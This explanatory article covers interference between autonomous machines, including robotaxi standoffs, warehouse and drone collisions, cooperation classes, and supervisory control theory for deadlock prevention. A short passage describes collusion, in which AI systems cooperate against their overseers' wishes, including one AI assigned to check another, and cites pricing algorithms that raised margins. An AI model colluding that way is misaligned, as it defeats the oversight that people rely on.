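# Preventing interference between robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines by supervising how they coordinate

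## How can machines that are each safe alone be unsafe together?

Interference between autonomous machines occurs when one machine's action makes another's unsafe, impossible or ineffective. It can happen even when none of them has a fault. It arises wherever machines share something. Driverless cars share junctions, warehouse robots share aisles and lifts, drones share low airspace, and two programs may share a single robot arm. Most methods for preventing interference rely on a supervisor, a person or program that observes several machines and can forbid, delay or replace their actions.

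Suppose two automated cars reach an unmarked junction at the same moment, one from the south and one from the west, and both are due to drive straight across. Each car's software predicts that the paths will cross, so each car correctly brakes, and they don't collide. But each car now faces a stationary vehicle that might set off at any time, so the reason for braking still holds, and neither car moves again. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from almost exactly this case in *COSAFE*, a paper on supervising mixed traffic. In their version, a safety program takes over each car separately and prevents the crash, but the cars end up waiting for each other. They trace such failures to "locally reasonable yet jointly incompatible decisions".

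This junction illustrates most of the field's basic vocabulary. A conflict is a pair of planned or current actions that the machines cannot both carry out safely, such as driving along the two crossing paths. The patch of road where the paths meet is a shared resource, a space or device that only a limited number of machines may use at once, here one. The standstill is a deadlock, in which each machine in a group waits for another in the group, so none moves. Software that used a camera above the junction to detect or predict the standstill would be a monitor, which does not itself act. It would be a supervisor if it also had the authority to send one car through and hold the other.

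Each car in the example already had its own safeguard. Runtime assurance checks a machine's behaviour while it operates and switches to a safe action when a check fails. For a car, that action is usually to slow down or stop. An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip safely enters a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is often a stop. This works well for a car considered alone, but a stopped car is an obstacle to the cars around it. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). Two cars that stand still forever satisfy every safety property about collisions between them, so Wang and colleagues class deadlock as a liveness hazard. They argue that detecting a deadlock requires a view of the whole scene, which neither car has.

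### Drawing a deadlock

A wait-for graph is a diagram with an arrow from each machine to the one it is waiting for. The graph for the junction has two dots, A for the car from the south and B for the car from the west. Neither car can go until the other is out of the way, so one arrow runs from A to B and another from B to A. The arrows form a closed loop, which means the cars are deadlocked. If a supervisor gives A priority, A no longer has to wait for B, so the arrow from A to B disappears and the loop is broken. Car A drives off, and then B can go too.

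The drawing also helps in deciding which machine to move. Suppose a third car, C, pulls up behind A. It is also stuck, but no arrow points to it, so it is outside the loop and backing it away would not free the other cars. A stationary car with no outgoing arrow has a different problem. It may have failed to restart at a green light, or its sensors may be falsely detecting an obstacle. Wang and colleagues call this stalling and distinguish it from deadlock. The distinction is sensible because deciding who goes first doesn't help a car that isn't waiting for another car.

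Wang and colleagues take their idea of deadlock from the Coffman conditions, which date from a 1971 article on computer programs competing for the same resources. Two robots facing each other in a one-lane warehouse aisle meet all four conditions. Only one robot fits on a given stretch of floor, each robot occupies its own stretch while it waits for the next, nothing can take a stretch away from the robot standing on it, and each robot is waiting for the stretch the other occupies. Deadlock cannot form if any one condition is missing, which is why many preventive methods work by removing one. The conditions fit the junction a little more loosely, since both cars may have stopped before the crossing and neither occupies it. Each car's planned path then blocks the other, so Wang and colleagues count planned as well as occupied road.

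A closed loop in these graphs proves a deadlock when each machine in it needs one particular thing. If a robot could use either of two lifts, a loop shows only that a deadlock is possible, because the second lift may come free and break the loop.

Why does neither car simply go first? *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) attributes deadlocks between robots to symmetry in their situation, and includes a calculation of how much asymmetry would be enough. Two robots of length *l* approach a narrow point, both at distance *d* and both at about speed *v*, with one slower by a small amount *ε*. The slower robot arrives after a time *d*/(*v* − *ε*). By then the faster one must have travelled *d* + *l*, so that its whole body is clear. If it multiplies its speed by *ζ*, that takes (*d* + *l*)/(*ζv*). Setting the second time no longer than the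 first gives

*ζ* ≥ (1 + *l*/*d*)(1 − *ε*/*v*).

When the robots are one body length from the narrow point and their speeds are nearly equal, the right-hand side of the formula approaches 2, so one robot has to double its speed or the other has to halve its own. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) states this limit as a theorem. At ten body lengths, a speed change of only about 10 per cent is enough. The robots need a larger adjustment the closer they get, which is a large part of the case for resolving conflicts in advance.

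Identical software makes the symmetry worse, since two copies of a program in mirror-image situations tend to respond in mirror-image ways. Müller's (2025) dissertation on warehouse robots, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, opens with an epigraph from al-Ghazali about a thirsty man who cannot take either of two equally good glasses of water. Müller notes that autonomous mobile robots make a warehouse more flexible but also raise the risk of deadlock, which reduces the warehouse's throughput and reliability.

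### Other ways to interfere

Collision is the obvious kind of interference, and it can happen even when every machine checks first that its path is clear. For example, two robots reach a crossing from different aisles, each finds it empty, and both enter. Both checks were accurate when the robots made them, but neither robot could check what the other would do in the next second.

In a livelock, unlike a deadlock, the machines keep moving but make no progress. For example, two robots meet in a corridor, both back up to let the other through, both find the corridor clear, and both come forward again. People who do this on a pavement usually resolve it with a glance, but robots running the same rule with the same timing can continue until a battery runs down. 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of a video from Austin, Texas, describes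 what appears to be a near-livelock among robotaxis, in which a Tesla reversed and advanced repeatedly without clearing a narrow street. A monitor that checks only for stationary machines will miss a livelock. A cure for deadlock can also cause livelock if every machine in the loop applies it at once, so the usual remedy is to make sure that only one of them acts.

Machines can also interfere without meeting, by sending contradictory commands to one device. For example, a packing program might command a robot arm to lower a box into a tray while a cleaning program commands it to withdraw so that a brush can pass. Each command is right for its own task, but the arm may obey whichever came last or jerk between the two, and drop the box either way. A supervisor would treat the arm as a shared resource and grant it to one program at a time. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues,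 2025), a research overview from Meta, treats the allocation of limited resources and robots that "physically interfere with one another" as parts of the same coordination problem. Its remedies range from a central controller for small systems to distributed algorithms for large ones.

Finally, one fault can affect a whole fleet. It can spread from machine to machine, as when one robot wrongly reports a blocked aisle and the others all reroute into the same remaining corridor. The machines can also share the fault from the start. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, describe how cloud services and over-the-air updates connect a whole fleet to shared maps and models, and stress that failures rarely stay in the part of a system where they began. A bad map update could therefore make a hundred cars stop at the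 same bridge on the same morning. Even correct behaviour can block a street when many cars share it. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, reports that twenty-three Waymo robotaxis lined up behind one van in San Francisco because a double solid line kept them from passing it.

### Do the machines want the same thing?

The kinds of interference above describe what happens physically. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the goals of the machines involved, which matters for choosing a remedy. It calls a failure among machines with the same goal miscoordination. A failure counts as conflict if the machines' goals differ but overlap and some other outcome would have left one party better off and nobody worse off. Collusion is cooperation that the people in charge did not want, as in German petrol pricing, where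 the spread of price-setting algorithms after 2017 raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors.

Traffic and robotics engineers say that two crossing paths are in conflict, even if one company owns both cars and only wants both to arrive. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" in a different sense, which they acknowledge is broad. "Conflicting goals" is a clearer term when goals are the issue.

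Machines that share exactly the same goal can still coordinate very badly. Hammond and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one copy to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in American practice, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. A separate model described road scenes to both copies, and each copy chose an action. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The experiment was small and the researchers built the clash into it, so the figures are no guide to how often real fleets would fail this way. But training each driver to follow its local rules better did make the pair much worse at clearing a path.

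Physical fleets mostly face miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues think truly shared goals are most likely when a single owner deploys many machines on one task. A warehouse is a clear example. They extend the idea to two autonomous vehicles on the same road, because a crash would harm both far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit either. That seems right about crashes but is less convincing about delay. One car has to cross a junction second, and two rival taxi companies would each slightly prefer it to be the other's, so their goals conflict a little even though both want to avoid a crash.

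Collusion is harder to picture among forklifts, but it becomes relevant when one AI system is assigned to check another. Hammond and colleagues point out that many AI safety schemes depend on the systems not cooperating.

Machines with the same goal have no reason to lie to each other, so in principle one can announce its plan and the others can adjust. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, while problems from conflicting goals and collusion could get worse as the systems become more capable. They make an exception for split-second decisions and for settings where communication is impractical, and much road traffic fits that description.

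### How much cooperation is there?

Road engineers have a standard vocabulary for how far vehicles cooperate, called J3216. It is published by SAE International, which also defines the levels of driving automation, and was last revised in April 2025. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) covers machine-to-machine messages that support automated driving. FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2025), part of an EU-funded glossary, uses the 2021 edition to describe the standard's four classes, A to D, each of which involves more cooperation than the one before.

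| Class | Motto in the standard | What the receiving machine must do | Human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: status-sharing | "Here I am, and here is what I see" | Nothing; it may use the information | Can take part with a suitable device |
| B: intent-sharing | "This is what I plan to do" | Nothing; it may use the information | Can take part with a suitable device |
| C: agreement-seeking | "Let's do this together" | Negotiate a plan, though it may later depart from it | Left out of the joint planning |
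| D: prescriptive | "I will do as directed" | Comply | Cannot take part |

In Class A, a car might broadcast its own speed and that of the vehicle ahead so that a car behind can adjust. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) also gives the example of a roadside device that warns of a pedestrian near a crossing. In Class B, machines also share their plans, such as a coming lane change. In Class C, they propose plans to each other and accept or reject them, but only Class D is binding. Under the definition in FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), every participant in Class C must still drive competently whatever the others do.

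At the junction, Class A would probably change nothing, since each car can already detect that the other has stopped. Class B might not help either, because both cars could announce a plan to wait and remain deadlocked. An agreement under Class C would end the deadlock if both companies' software could negotiate in the same terms, and an instruction under Class D would end it at once.

Most human drivers fall outside all of the standard's four classes. They cooperate constantly, but they do it with indicators, headlights and hand gestures. FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025) places turn signals and gestures outside the standard's scope. A driver whose car has a transmitter can take part in Classes A and B, but not in Class D, because the device that receives the order does not control the car.

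Robotaxis from different companies are in much the same position for now. According to 快科技, the three companies' cars in Austin each act on their own sensors and software and cannot communicate across brands. If so, not even Class A applies between them. In its scope statement, SAE disclaims any suggestion that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. Within a single company, coordination can be much closer. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) lists fleet operations centres directing their own vehicles as an example of Class D.

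A centrally run warehouse is off the public road, so J3216 does not cover it, but the standard's Class D, prescriptive cooperation, describes it well. The supervisor there is usually a fleet manager, software that assigns tasks and routes, which the robots follow. Prescriptive cooperation depends on a prior understanding that the receiving machine will obey certain commands in certain circumstances, rather than on the machine's willingness. A warehouse owner can create that understanding by buying the robots and configuring them. Two taxi companies whose cars meet at a junction have no common owner to do this, and the transport authority is the only outside party that, under the Class D definition, may have power over any relevant road user.

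## What interference has been seen in deployed fleets?

Pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed one vehicle each from Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla stuck on the same narrow street, less than eight weeks after Tesla opened its two-seat Cybercab to the public on September 4, 2026. Austin is the only city where all three companies run driverless taxi services, according to 快科技. Waymo has sold rides there since March 2025 and has about 250 cars covering 140 square miles. Zoox arrived in March 2026 with a vehicle that has no steering wheel or pedals.

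*First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) calls an encounter between a Waymo, a Zoox and a Cybercab the first three-way standoff on film, after earlier "duels" between two robotaxis. The Waymo and the Zoox met head-on between rows of parked cars, and the Cybercab got caught up in the standoff. The person who filmed it said the Waymo kept edging forward without giving way, while the Cybercab reversed to try to make room. Neither account mentions an injury or explains how the vehicles got out.

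This looks like interference in the strict sense, because each vehicle could probably have driven down the street if the other two had been elsewhere. The same test helps with every case below. If a machine would have failed even without the others, the failure has another cause, such as a software bug or a phone network outage, which may have affected several machines at once. A supervisor that only decides which machine goes first can't fix those causes.

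### Robotaxis that block each other

A second Austin standoff followed within days. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relays the account of Chase Dowling, a passenger in the Cybercab, who posted photographs on November 3. Dowling wrote that a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, just as another Waymo came up behind. The Cybercab's screen still read "Arriving soon". The account mentions no harm other than delay and doesn't say how the standoff ended.

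One car made an obvious mistake here. The Waymo behind did nothing wrong by queuing, but it blocked the Cybercab's way out. In a wait-for graph, the Cybercab and the Waymo in front point at each other, and the Waymo behind points at the Cybercab. Moving the last car in a queue doesn't ordinarily break a loop ahead of it, but it could have here because the Cybercab needed only one of the two Waymos to move. Waymo could therefore in principle have ended the standoff without Tesla's help.

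Cars from a single company also get in each other's way. On December 6, 2025, two empty Waymos touched on a dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third, coming downhill, could not get past. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the cars kept residents from leaving the street. Waymo told The Epoch Times that the two cars made "minor contact at a low speed" during a multi-point turn, according to California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's roadside staff then drove the vehicles back to the depot manually. This is the best documented of the standoffs, since the operator confirmed the contact and explained how the standoff ended.

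A blockage at a traffic light is much harder to classify. In a video from May 2026, California driver Emily Offenkrantz sits behind two stationary Waymos. Wilson reports in *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* that she waited through ten green lights before calling 911, with a line of cars behind her. She put the wait at about 50 minutes. The Nerd Stash describes the two Waymos as stuck a bit close to each other, which would fit a deadlock, but would fit equally well if one car had stalled and blocked the other, or if both had lost contact with the company. The video lasts only 91 seconds, so the 50-minute figure depends on the driver's account, and footage taken from behind can't show why either car's software kept it stationary.

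Similar videos have come from other cities. Miami New Times describes a 21-second clip of two Waymos sitting motionless near Fifth Street and Alton Road in Miami Beach. In Atlanta, three Waymos held up traffic at a light, and a bystander in the video, quoted by Motor1, complained that the cars were treating the light as red. If the bystander was right, all three cars had misread the same signal and weren't interfering with each other.

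### July 4, 2026, in San Francisco

Far more cars got stuck after the Independence Day fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge was closed, the crowd was larger than expected, and many people lost phone service. Dozens of Waymos stopped in and around the Presidio, the park at the bridge's southern end, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A line of them blocked Edie Road, a key connecting road in the park. More than 30 others filled the show's only parking area for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). The mayor wrote to the state that the cars were already having trouble before the fireworks began, and that the gridlock trapped city shuttle buses.

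Some of the cars ran out of charge. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that people saw Waymos sit still for as long as 20 minutes, and that Waymo employees and the fire department needed several hours to clear them. Tow trucks took some away. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) notes that Waymo has confirmed the dead batteries but not how many cars they affected.

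It is unclear how much of this was interference, because the jam was a common cause that held up human drivers too. Uber told the city's supervisors that at 9 p.m. two thirds of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less. Uber blamed a few road obstructions by Waymos for spreading the gridlock, but it competes with Waymo, and its speed figures show only how bad the traffic was. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, wants the state to consider banning Waymos from the streets during major events, but he called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things".

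The cars probably began to interfere with each other once the first ones had stopped. A Waymo with a flat battery blocks the Waymo behind it, which keeps using power while it waits and so can run out sooner. Only the company's vehicle logs could show whether that happened on July 4. KQED quotes Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, on a similar chain reaction in other incidents, in which the first car in a long line can't determine how to proceed and the rest "turn into paperweights". This is stalling rather than deadlock, so somebody has to restart or tow the first car.

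The cars may also have competed for human help. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, told ABC7 that a stuck car without a connection can't get assistance, and that Waymo has only "a few dozen" remote assistants. Suppose 100 cars call at once, there are 40 assistants, and each car takes five minutes. The last 20 cars then wait ten minutes for help, even with perfect phone service. Each call is reasonable by itself but delays help for the other cars.

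Two Waymos also drove over lit fireworks in the city that weekend. This had nothing to do with other automated cars, but the conflicting coverage shows that news reports can be unreliable on details. ABC7 says a car carrying passengers did not catch fire but an empty one did. Trock says both burned. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, counts one fire. ABC7 and Trock agree that nobody was hurt.

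Other mass stoppages also began with something that affected many cars at once. One began with a power cut on December 20, 2025, which Waymo told California regulators had hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Another was the stoppage of robotaxis in Wuhan.

### Warehouses and the air

Ocado, a British online grocer, runs warehouses in which robots travel on a grid above stacks of crates, passing very close to one another. On July 16, 2021, a fire broke out at its warehouse in Erith, south-east London. Ocado said the fire started when three robots collided on the grid. About 100 firefighters attended, and nobody was reported hurt. Ocado said the fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid, but it had to cancel customers' orders while the site was shut.

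The Erith fire counts as interference because the collision that caused it could not have happened with only one robot on the grid. It happened in about the most favourable setting for coordination, with one owner, one type of robot and no human drivers. Ocado's announcement did not explain why the robots collided, and the right prevention depends on the cause. Better scheduling would help if the software had sent two robots to the same square, but it would do little if a broken part had kept a robot from stopping.

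Two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on October 1, 2025. Local police said the drones were flying one behind the other. Both were badly damaged, Amazon paused deliveries in the area for a couple of days, and the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened investigations. The drones did not touch, neither pushed the other off course, and either would presumably have hit the crane by itself, so this was mostly not a coordination failure.

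Waymo had a very similar case on the ground, and issued a recall in February 2024 after two of its cars hit the same truck within minutes of each other (Fortune, 2025). The truck was being towed at an odd angle, and Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted the truck's motion both times. Keeping the two cars further apart would not have corrected the prediction. In both this case and the Arizona one, a supervisor might still have prevented the second crash by treating the first as a warning and stopping every other machine on the route, if the first crash could be recognised quickly enough.

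The most serious injury among these cases occurred on December 21, 2024, when drones collided during a show above Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. One flew into the crowd and struck a seven-year-old boy, who needed heart surgery. The NTSB's preliminary report found that a file of launch parameters was missing and the centre of the show was out of alignment. Together, these preparation errors put the drones on the wrong flight paths, led to several collisions, and shrank the safety zone between the drones and the audience.

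Drones in a show generally follow paths that a designer has checked against each other beforehand. The check holds only if every drone measures its path from the same origin and in the same direction. If some drones rotate the whole pattern by 5 degrees and the rest don't, the two groups' positions for a point 100 metres from the centre will differ by almost 9 metres. That is easily enough to put two drones in the same place. A common cause, such as a setup error, can therefore produce interference. The drones in Orlando did hit each other, but checking the setup before launch is a better remedy than programming each drone to give way.

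### How often does it happen?

These cases show that interference occurs in working fleets, but not how often. People film robotaxis that are stuck and ignore the ones that pass each other smoothly. The 50-minute blockage drew more than 4.3 million views, by Wilson's count, but there is no comparable count of junctions that two Waymos crossed without trouble.

Crash reports are more systematic. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a standing order has required named manufacturers and operators since June 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Searching these reports for crashes between two automated vehicles could help measure interference, but such crashes are easy to miscount. Waymo (2025), in release notes for its public safety data, describes a single federal report that takes up two rows in its data file because it covers two Waymos. Counting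 rows would record this as two crashes. One of the Waymos was parked in a valid space, so a researcher would also have to decide whether hitting a parked car counts as a failure of coordination. If cars from two companies collided, each company might file its own report, and the researcher would need to match the duplicates.

Many of the reported crashes are also very minor. *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), judged that only 22 per cent of the crashes reported for highly automated vehicles would, or might, have been worth reporting to the police. By contrast, Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that institute researchers working on Waymo discarded only about 25 per cent of reports, as duplicates, off-road events or crashes too small for the police. *Rise of the machines* covers other companies as well as Waymo, which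 may explain part of the gap. Leaving out small crashes loses evidence of interference. The contact on the dead-end street in San Francisco was trivial as a crash but still closed the street.

Calculating a crash rate also requires knowing how many miles were driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that companies must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so researchers can calculate that it has 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, as Axios reports. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, over a period in which Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. These findings are good evidence that the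 cars are safe in ordinary traffic, but they provide little evidence of how the cars handle each other, because most of that traffic is still human.

Standoffs should be measured against how often automated vehicles meet rather than how many miles they drive, because meetings grow faster than the fleet. Waymo's 250 cars in Austin make 31,125 possible pairs (250 × 249 ÷ 2). With 500 cars there would be 124,750, about four times as many. If the cars stayed in the same area and kept the same hours, doubling the fleet would double the miles and roughly quadruple the meetings. Standoffs per mile would then double even if the software handled each meeting as well as before. A company's good record with a thinly spread fleet is therefore weak evidence about a dense one, and the number of automated vehicles in Austin is growing. Alvarez reports that the vehicles registered to Tesla's robotaxi service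 across Texas passed 1,000 in late October 2026.

Federal crash reports don't cover blockages without a crash, so the public learns about them from bystanders, city officials and whatever the company decides to release. On July 4, Waymo reported disruption to "several" vehicles, while ABC7 reported dozens. IIHS wants regulators to make every operator disclose its mileage, and Waymo supports better reporting. Mileage data would improve crash-rate estimates, but measuring interference would require a log of every long stop, with its duration, its cause and the other automated vehicles nearby.

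## How can a supervisor stop two machines from claiming the same space or device?

The cars in the Austin standoffs had no shared supervisor, but when machines do have one, engineers can work out in advance exactly which moves it must forbid. The standard method is supervisory control theory, which the control engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s and set out in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). The theory describes machines with finite automata, which are simple diagrams of states and the moves between them. One anonymous reviewer wrote that these "have no place in control engineering", and a third journal eventually published the paper, according to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018).

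The theory describes what a robot does only as a list of events, such as "A enters the corridor", in the order they happen. It leaves out speeds and exact positions. It models each machine as an event generator, which stays in one state until an event moves it to another. Events can happen at any time.

Engineers then sort the events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can prevent, such as a robot setting off from a stop line, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't, such as a breakdown. They also write a specification that lists what the machines must never do and what counts as finishing the job. The supervisor tracks events as they happen and disables any controllable event that would lead to a violation of the specification.

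A supervisor of this kind can disable a machine's actions but never orders it to move. Wonham and colleagues say they chose the word "supervisor" because a controller usually forces actions, although the theory can also represent forcing when needed. Holding a robot at a line requires much less knowledge of its software than driving it does, which is useful in a mixed fleet.

### One corridor and nine states

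Suppose robots A and B both have to pass through a corridor with room for one. Each robot is before the corridor, in it or after it, so the pair has 3 × 3 = 9 joint states. Entering is controllable because the supervisor can hold a robot at the entrance, but leaving is uncontrollable because the supervisor cannot decide when a robot inside comes out. The specification forbids the state with both robots in the corridor, which leaves eight allowed states.

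| | B before | B in | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A before** | Either may enter | Disable A's entry | A may enter |
| **A in** | Disable B's entry | Forbidden | Nothing to disable |
| **A after** | B may enter | Nothing to disable | Both finished |

The supervisor has to intervene in only two of the eight states to prevent a collision. Without it, two robots could each check that a crossing is empty and then both enter. The supervisor handles requests one at a time, so once it lets robot A in, the joint state has changed before it considers robot B.

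*Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (Baubekova, Goorden and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties of a supervisor computed by this method: safety, controllability, non-blocking and maximal permissiveness. Safety, the simplest, means that the machines obey every requirement in the specification.

Controllability means that the supervisor gets its way by restricting only controllable events. Let *L* be all the sequences of events that the machines could produce without supervision, and let *K* be the sequences that the specification allows. Let *K̄* be *K* together with every beginning of a sequence in *K*, and let Σ*ᵤ* be the set of uncontrollable events. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey of the theory, call *K* controllable if

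*K̄*Σ*ᵤ* ∩ *L* ⊆ *K̄*.

Whenever an uncontrollable event could physically follow a permitted history, the history with that event added must also be permitted. The corridor passes this test because only an entry can put a second robot inside, and the supervisor controls the entries.

The test fails if the robots need room to brake. Suppose there is a point in front of the corridor beyond which a robot can no longer stop in time. Each robot now has four states (waiting, committed, in and after), so there are 16 joint states. Going from waiting to committed is controllable, but going from committed to in is not. Forbidding "both in" is no longer enough, because if A is in and B is committed, B may enter before A leaves. The calculation therefore strikes out that state and its mirror image. It then has to strike out "both committed" too, since from there either robot can move uncontrollably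 into a state that has just gone. Nothing else changes on the next pass, so the calculation stops with 12 states. The corridor has in effect grown by one braking distance at each entrance. (Correcting a robot's speed so that it really does stop at the line is a job for continuous control.)

Non-blocking means that the machines can always finish. The engineer marks the joint states that count as finished, here "both after", and from every state the supervisor lets the machines reach, some sequence of events must lead to a marked one. Without this requirement, a supervisor that disabled every entry forever would be acceptable because it is safe.

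A maximally permissive supervisor disables no more than it must. Ramadge and Wonham proved that a single least restrictive supervisor exists in the basic theory, even though two different sets of restrictions might each be safe without either being looser than the other. If two sets of permitted sequences are both controllable, so is the set that combines them, and combining all such sets gives a single largest one.

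That result depends on the supervisor seeing every event as it happens. Ramadge and Wonham note that a best solution may not exist when messages take time to arrive or events can happen at exactly the same moment. Missing sensors cause a similar problem. In one of their examples, two vehicles use a one-way track of four sections between two stations, and the supervisor gets no signal when a vehicle passes from section one to section two. The policy they compute is safe but leaves much of the track empty, because it keeps the following vehicle in the station until the leading one has reached section four.

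### Two zones in opposite order

In the corridor, the supervisor refuses entry only when another robot is inside. That rule is simple enough to write without a theory, but the theory becomes more useful when a robot needs several spaces in turn.

Suppose robot A has to cross zone 1 and then zone 2, while robot B has to cross them in the opposite order. Each robot can be outside, in its first zone, in its second zone or finished, which makes 16 joint states. Mutual exclusion, the rule that no two robots may share a zone, removes the states "both in zone 1" and "both in zone 2". The robots can never reach one of the remaining 14, with A in zone 2 and B in zone 1, because they would have to pass through each other to swap zones.

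That leaves 13, one of which is a deadlock. If A is in zone 1 and B is in zone 2, each robot needs the zone that the other occupies, so the wait-for graph has a closed loop and neither robot can finish. Mutual exclusion alone permits this, because each robot entered an empty zone.

A non-blocking supervisor must prevent the trap by disabling the two entries that lead to it. It keeps B out of zone 2 while A is in zone 1, and keeps A out of zone 1 while B is in zone 2. To someone on the warehouse floor, this would look like a fault, because the machine is being kept out of a zone that is empty and, for now, safe to enter.

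Twelve joint states are left, and none of them has both robots inside. The least restrictive supervisor for this layout therefore admits one robot at a time to the pair of zones, as if they were one long corridor, so half of the space is always idle. No software could do better unless the layout or the routes changed, for example by widening one zone so that two robots could pass in it.

### Keeping the calculation small

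The method so far requires a list of joint states, which grows very fast as machines are added. Ten robots with three states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states. Each further robot triples the number, so twenty robots have about 3.5 billion. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which have about ten million joint states. Ramadge and Wonham showed that the time needed to compute a supervisor is polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states is exponential in the number of machines, so the computation can still take too long.

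A supervisor can be far smaller than the model used to compute it. Ramadge and Wonham's survey gives the example of a cat and a mouse in a five-room maze, which stand in for vehicles in an automated factory. The pair has 25 joint states, but the supervisor needs only two states. Roughly, whichever animal leaves its starting room first may roam, and the supervisor keeps the other shut in.

A more general remedy is to write a small supervisor for each rule and let a machine act only if all of them permit it. Ramadge and Wonham tried this on a small factory where two machines feed a three-slot buffer and a third takes parts out. Their rules covered the buffer and the order of repairs. A single supervisor for all the rules had 96 states and 302 transitions, while the modular version used simple counters. One counter subtracts the number of feeding machines at work from the number of empty slots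 and stops either feeder from starting when the result is zero. Together, the small supervisors permitted exactly what the large one did.

This doesn't always work. If each of the two zones has its own supervisor enforcing mutual exclusion there, the robots can always finish when either supervisor runs alone, but they can deadlock when both run. Wonham and colleagues call such supervisors "myopic" and point out that checking whether they will conflict can again take exponential effort.

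Grouping parts well can greatly reduce the number of states the supervisors need. Baubekova and colleagues worked with a small training production line sold by Festo, with six stations, 28 actuators and 59 sensors. A single supervisor for the line would have had about 2.2 × 10²⁵ states. An earlier method grouped parts that appear in the same requirements, which gave a tree of 24 supervisors with 50,638 states in total. Baubekova and colleagues also singled out, within each group, any part on which many of the others depend, and this gave 50 supervisors with 7,393 states in total.

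The choice of grouping matters, though. On a simpler model of a robot with two arms serving a press, singling out one such part for the whole system raised the total from 18,118 states to 125,880, while doing it group by group reduced the total to 5,089. The tree guarantees only that the combined system is safe and controllable. Except for a restricted class of requirements, someone still has to check separately that the combination is non-blocking, which is the property that the two zones lose.

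Petri nets give a shorter description. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move the tokens. A transition can fire only when every place that feeds it contains a token. For ten robots sharing one corridor, the net has three places for each robot (before, in and after the corridor) and one control place that starts with a single token. A robot takes that token when it enters and returns it when it leaves, so no other robot can enter in the meantime. The net needs only 31 places and 20 transitions, whereas a full list would contain thousands of joint states.

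*A Novel Supervisory Control Algorithm to Avoid Deadlock in a Manufacturing System* (2024) uses control places in this way. The control place turns an inequality into an equation. "At most one robot in the corridor" becomes "robots in the corridor plus tokens in the control place equals one", and the equation determines how the new place connects to the net. The paper is about plants in which resources fail, which makes tokens harder to manage. If a robot breaks down inside the corridor, it never returns the token, and no other robot can enter.

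A Petri net can also test a schedule before it runs. *Petri Net Modeling and Deadlock-Free Scheduling of Attachable Heterogeneous AGV Systems* (2025) turns a schedule for automated guided vehicles (AGVs), which carry loads around factories and warehouses, into a net with one transition for each step. It proves that if the schedule is feasible, the net never gets stuck before the end. The proof traces a step that can't happen back to an earlier step that hasn't happened either, and so on. Because a schedule has finitely many steps, the trail must eventually return to a step already on it, and that loop is a deadlock.

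A compact drawing can still have an enormous number of reachable states. Deciding whether a set of machines can still finish from a given state is NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast in every case. The problem becomes easy if every resource can hold at least two users. *OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on this fact to supervise AGVs on floors with one-way aisles.

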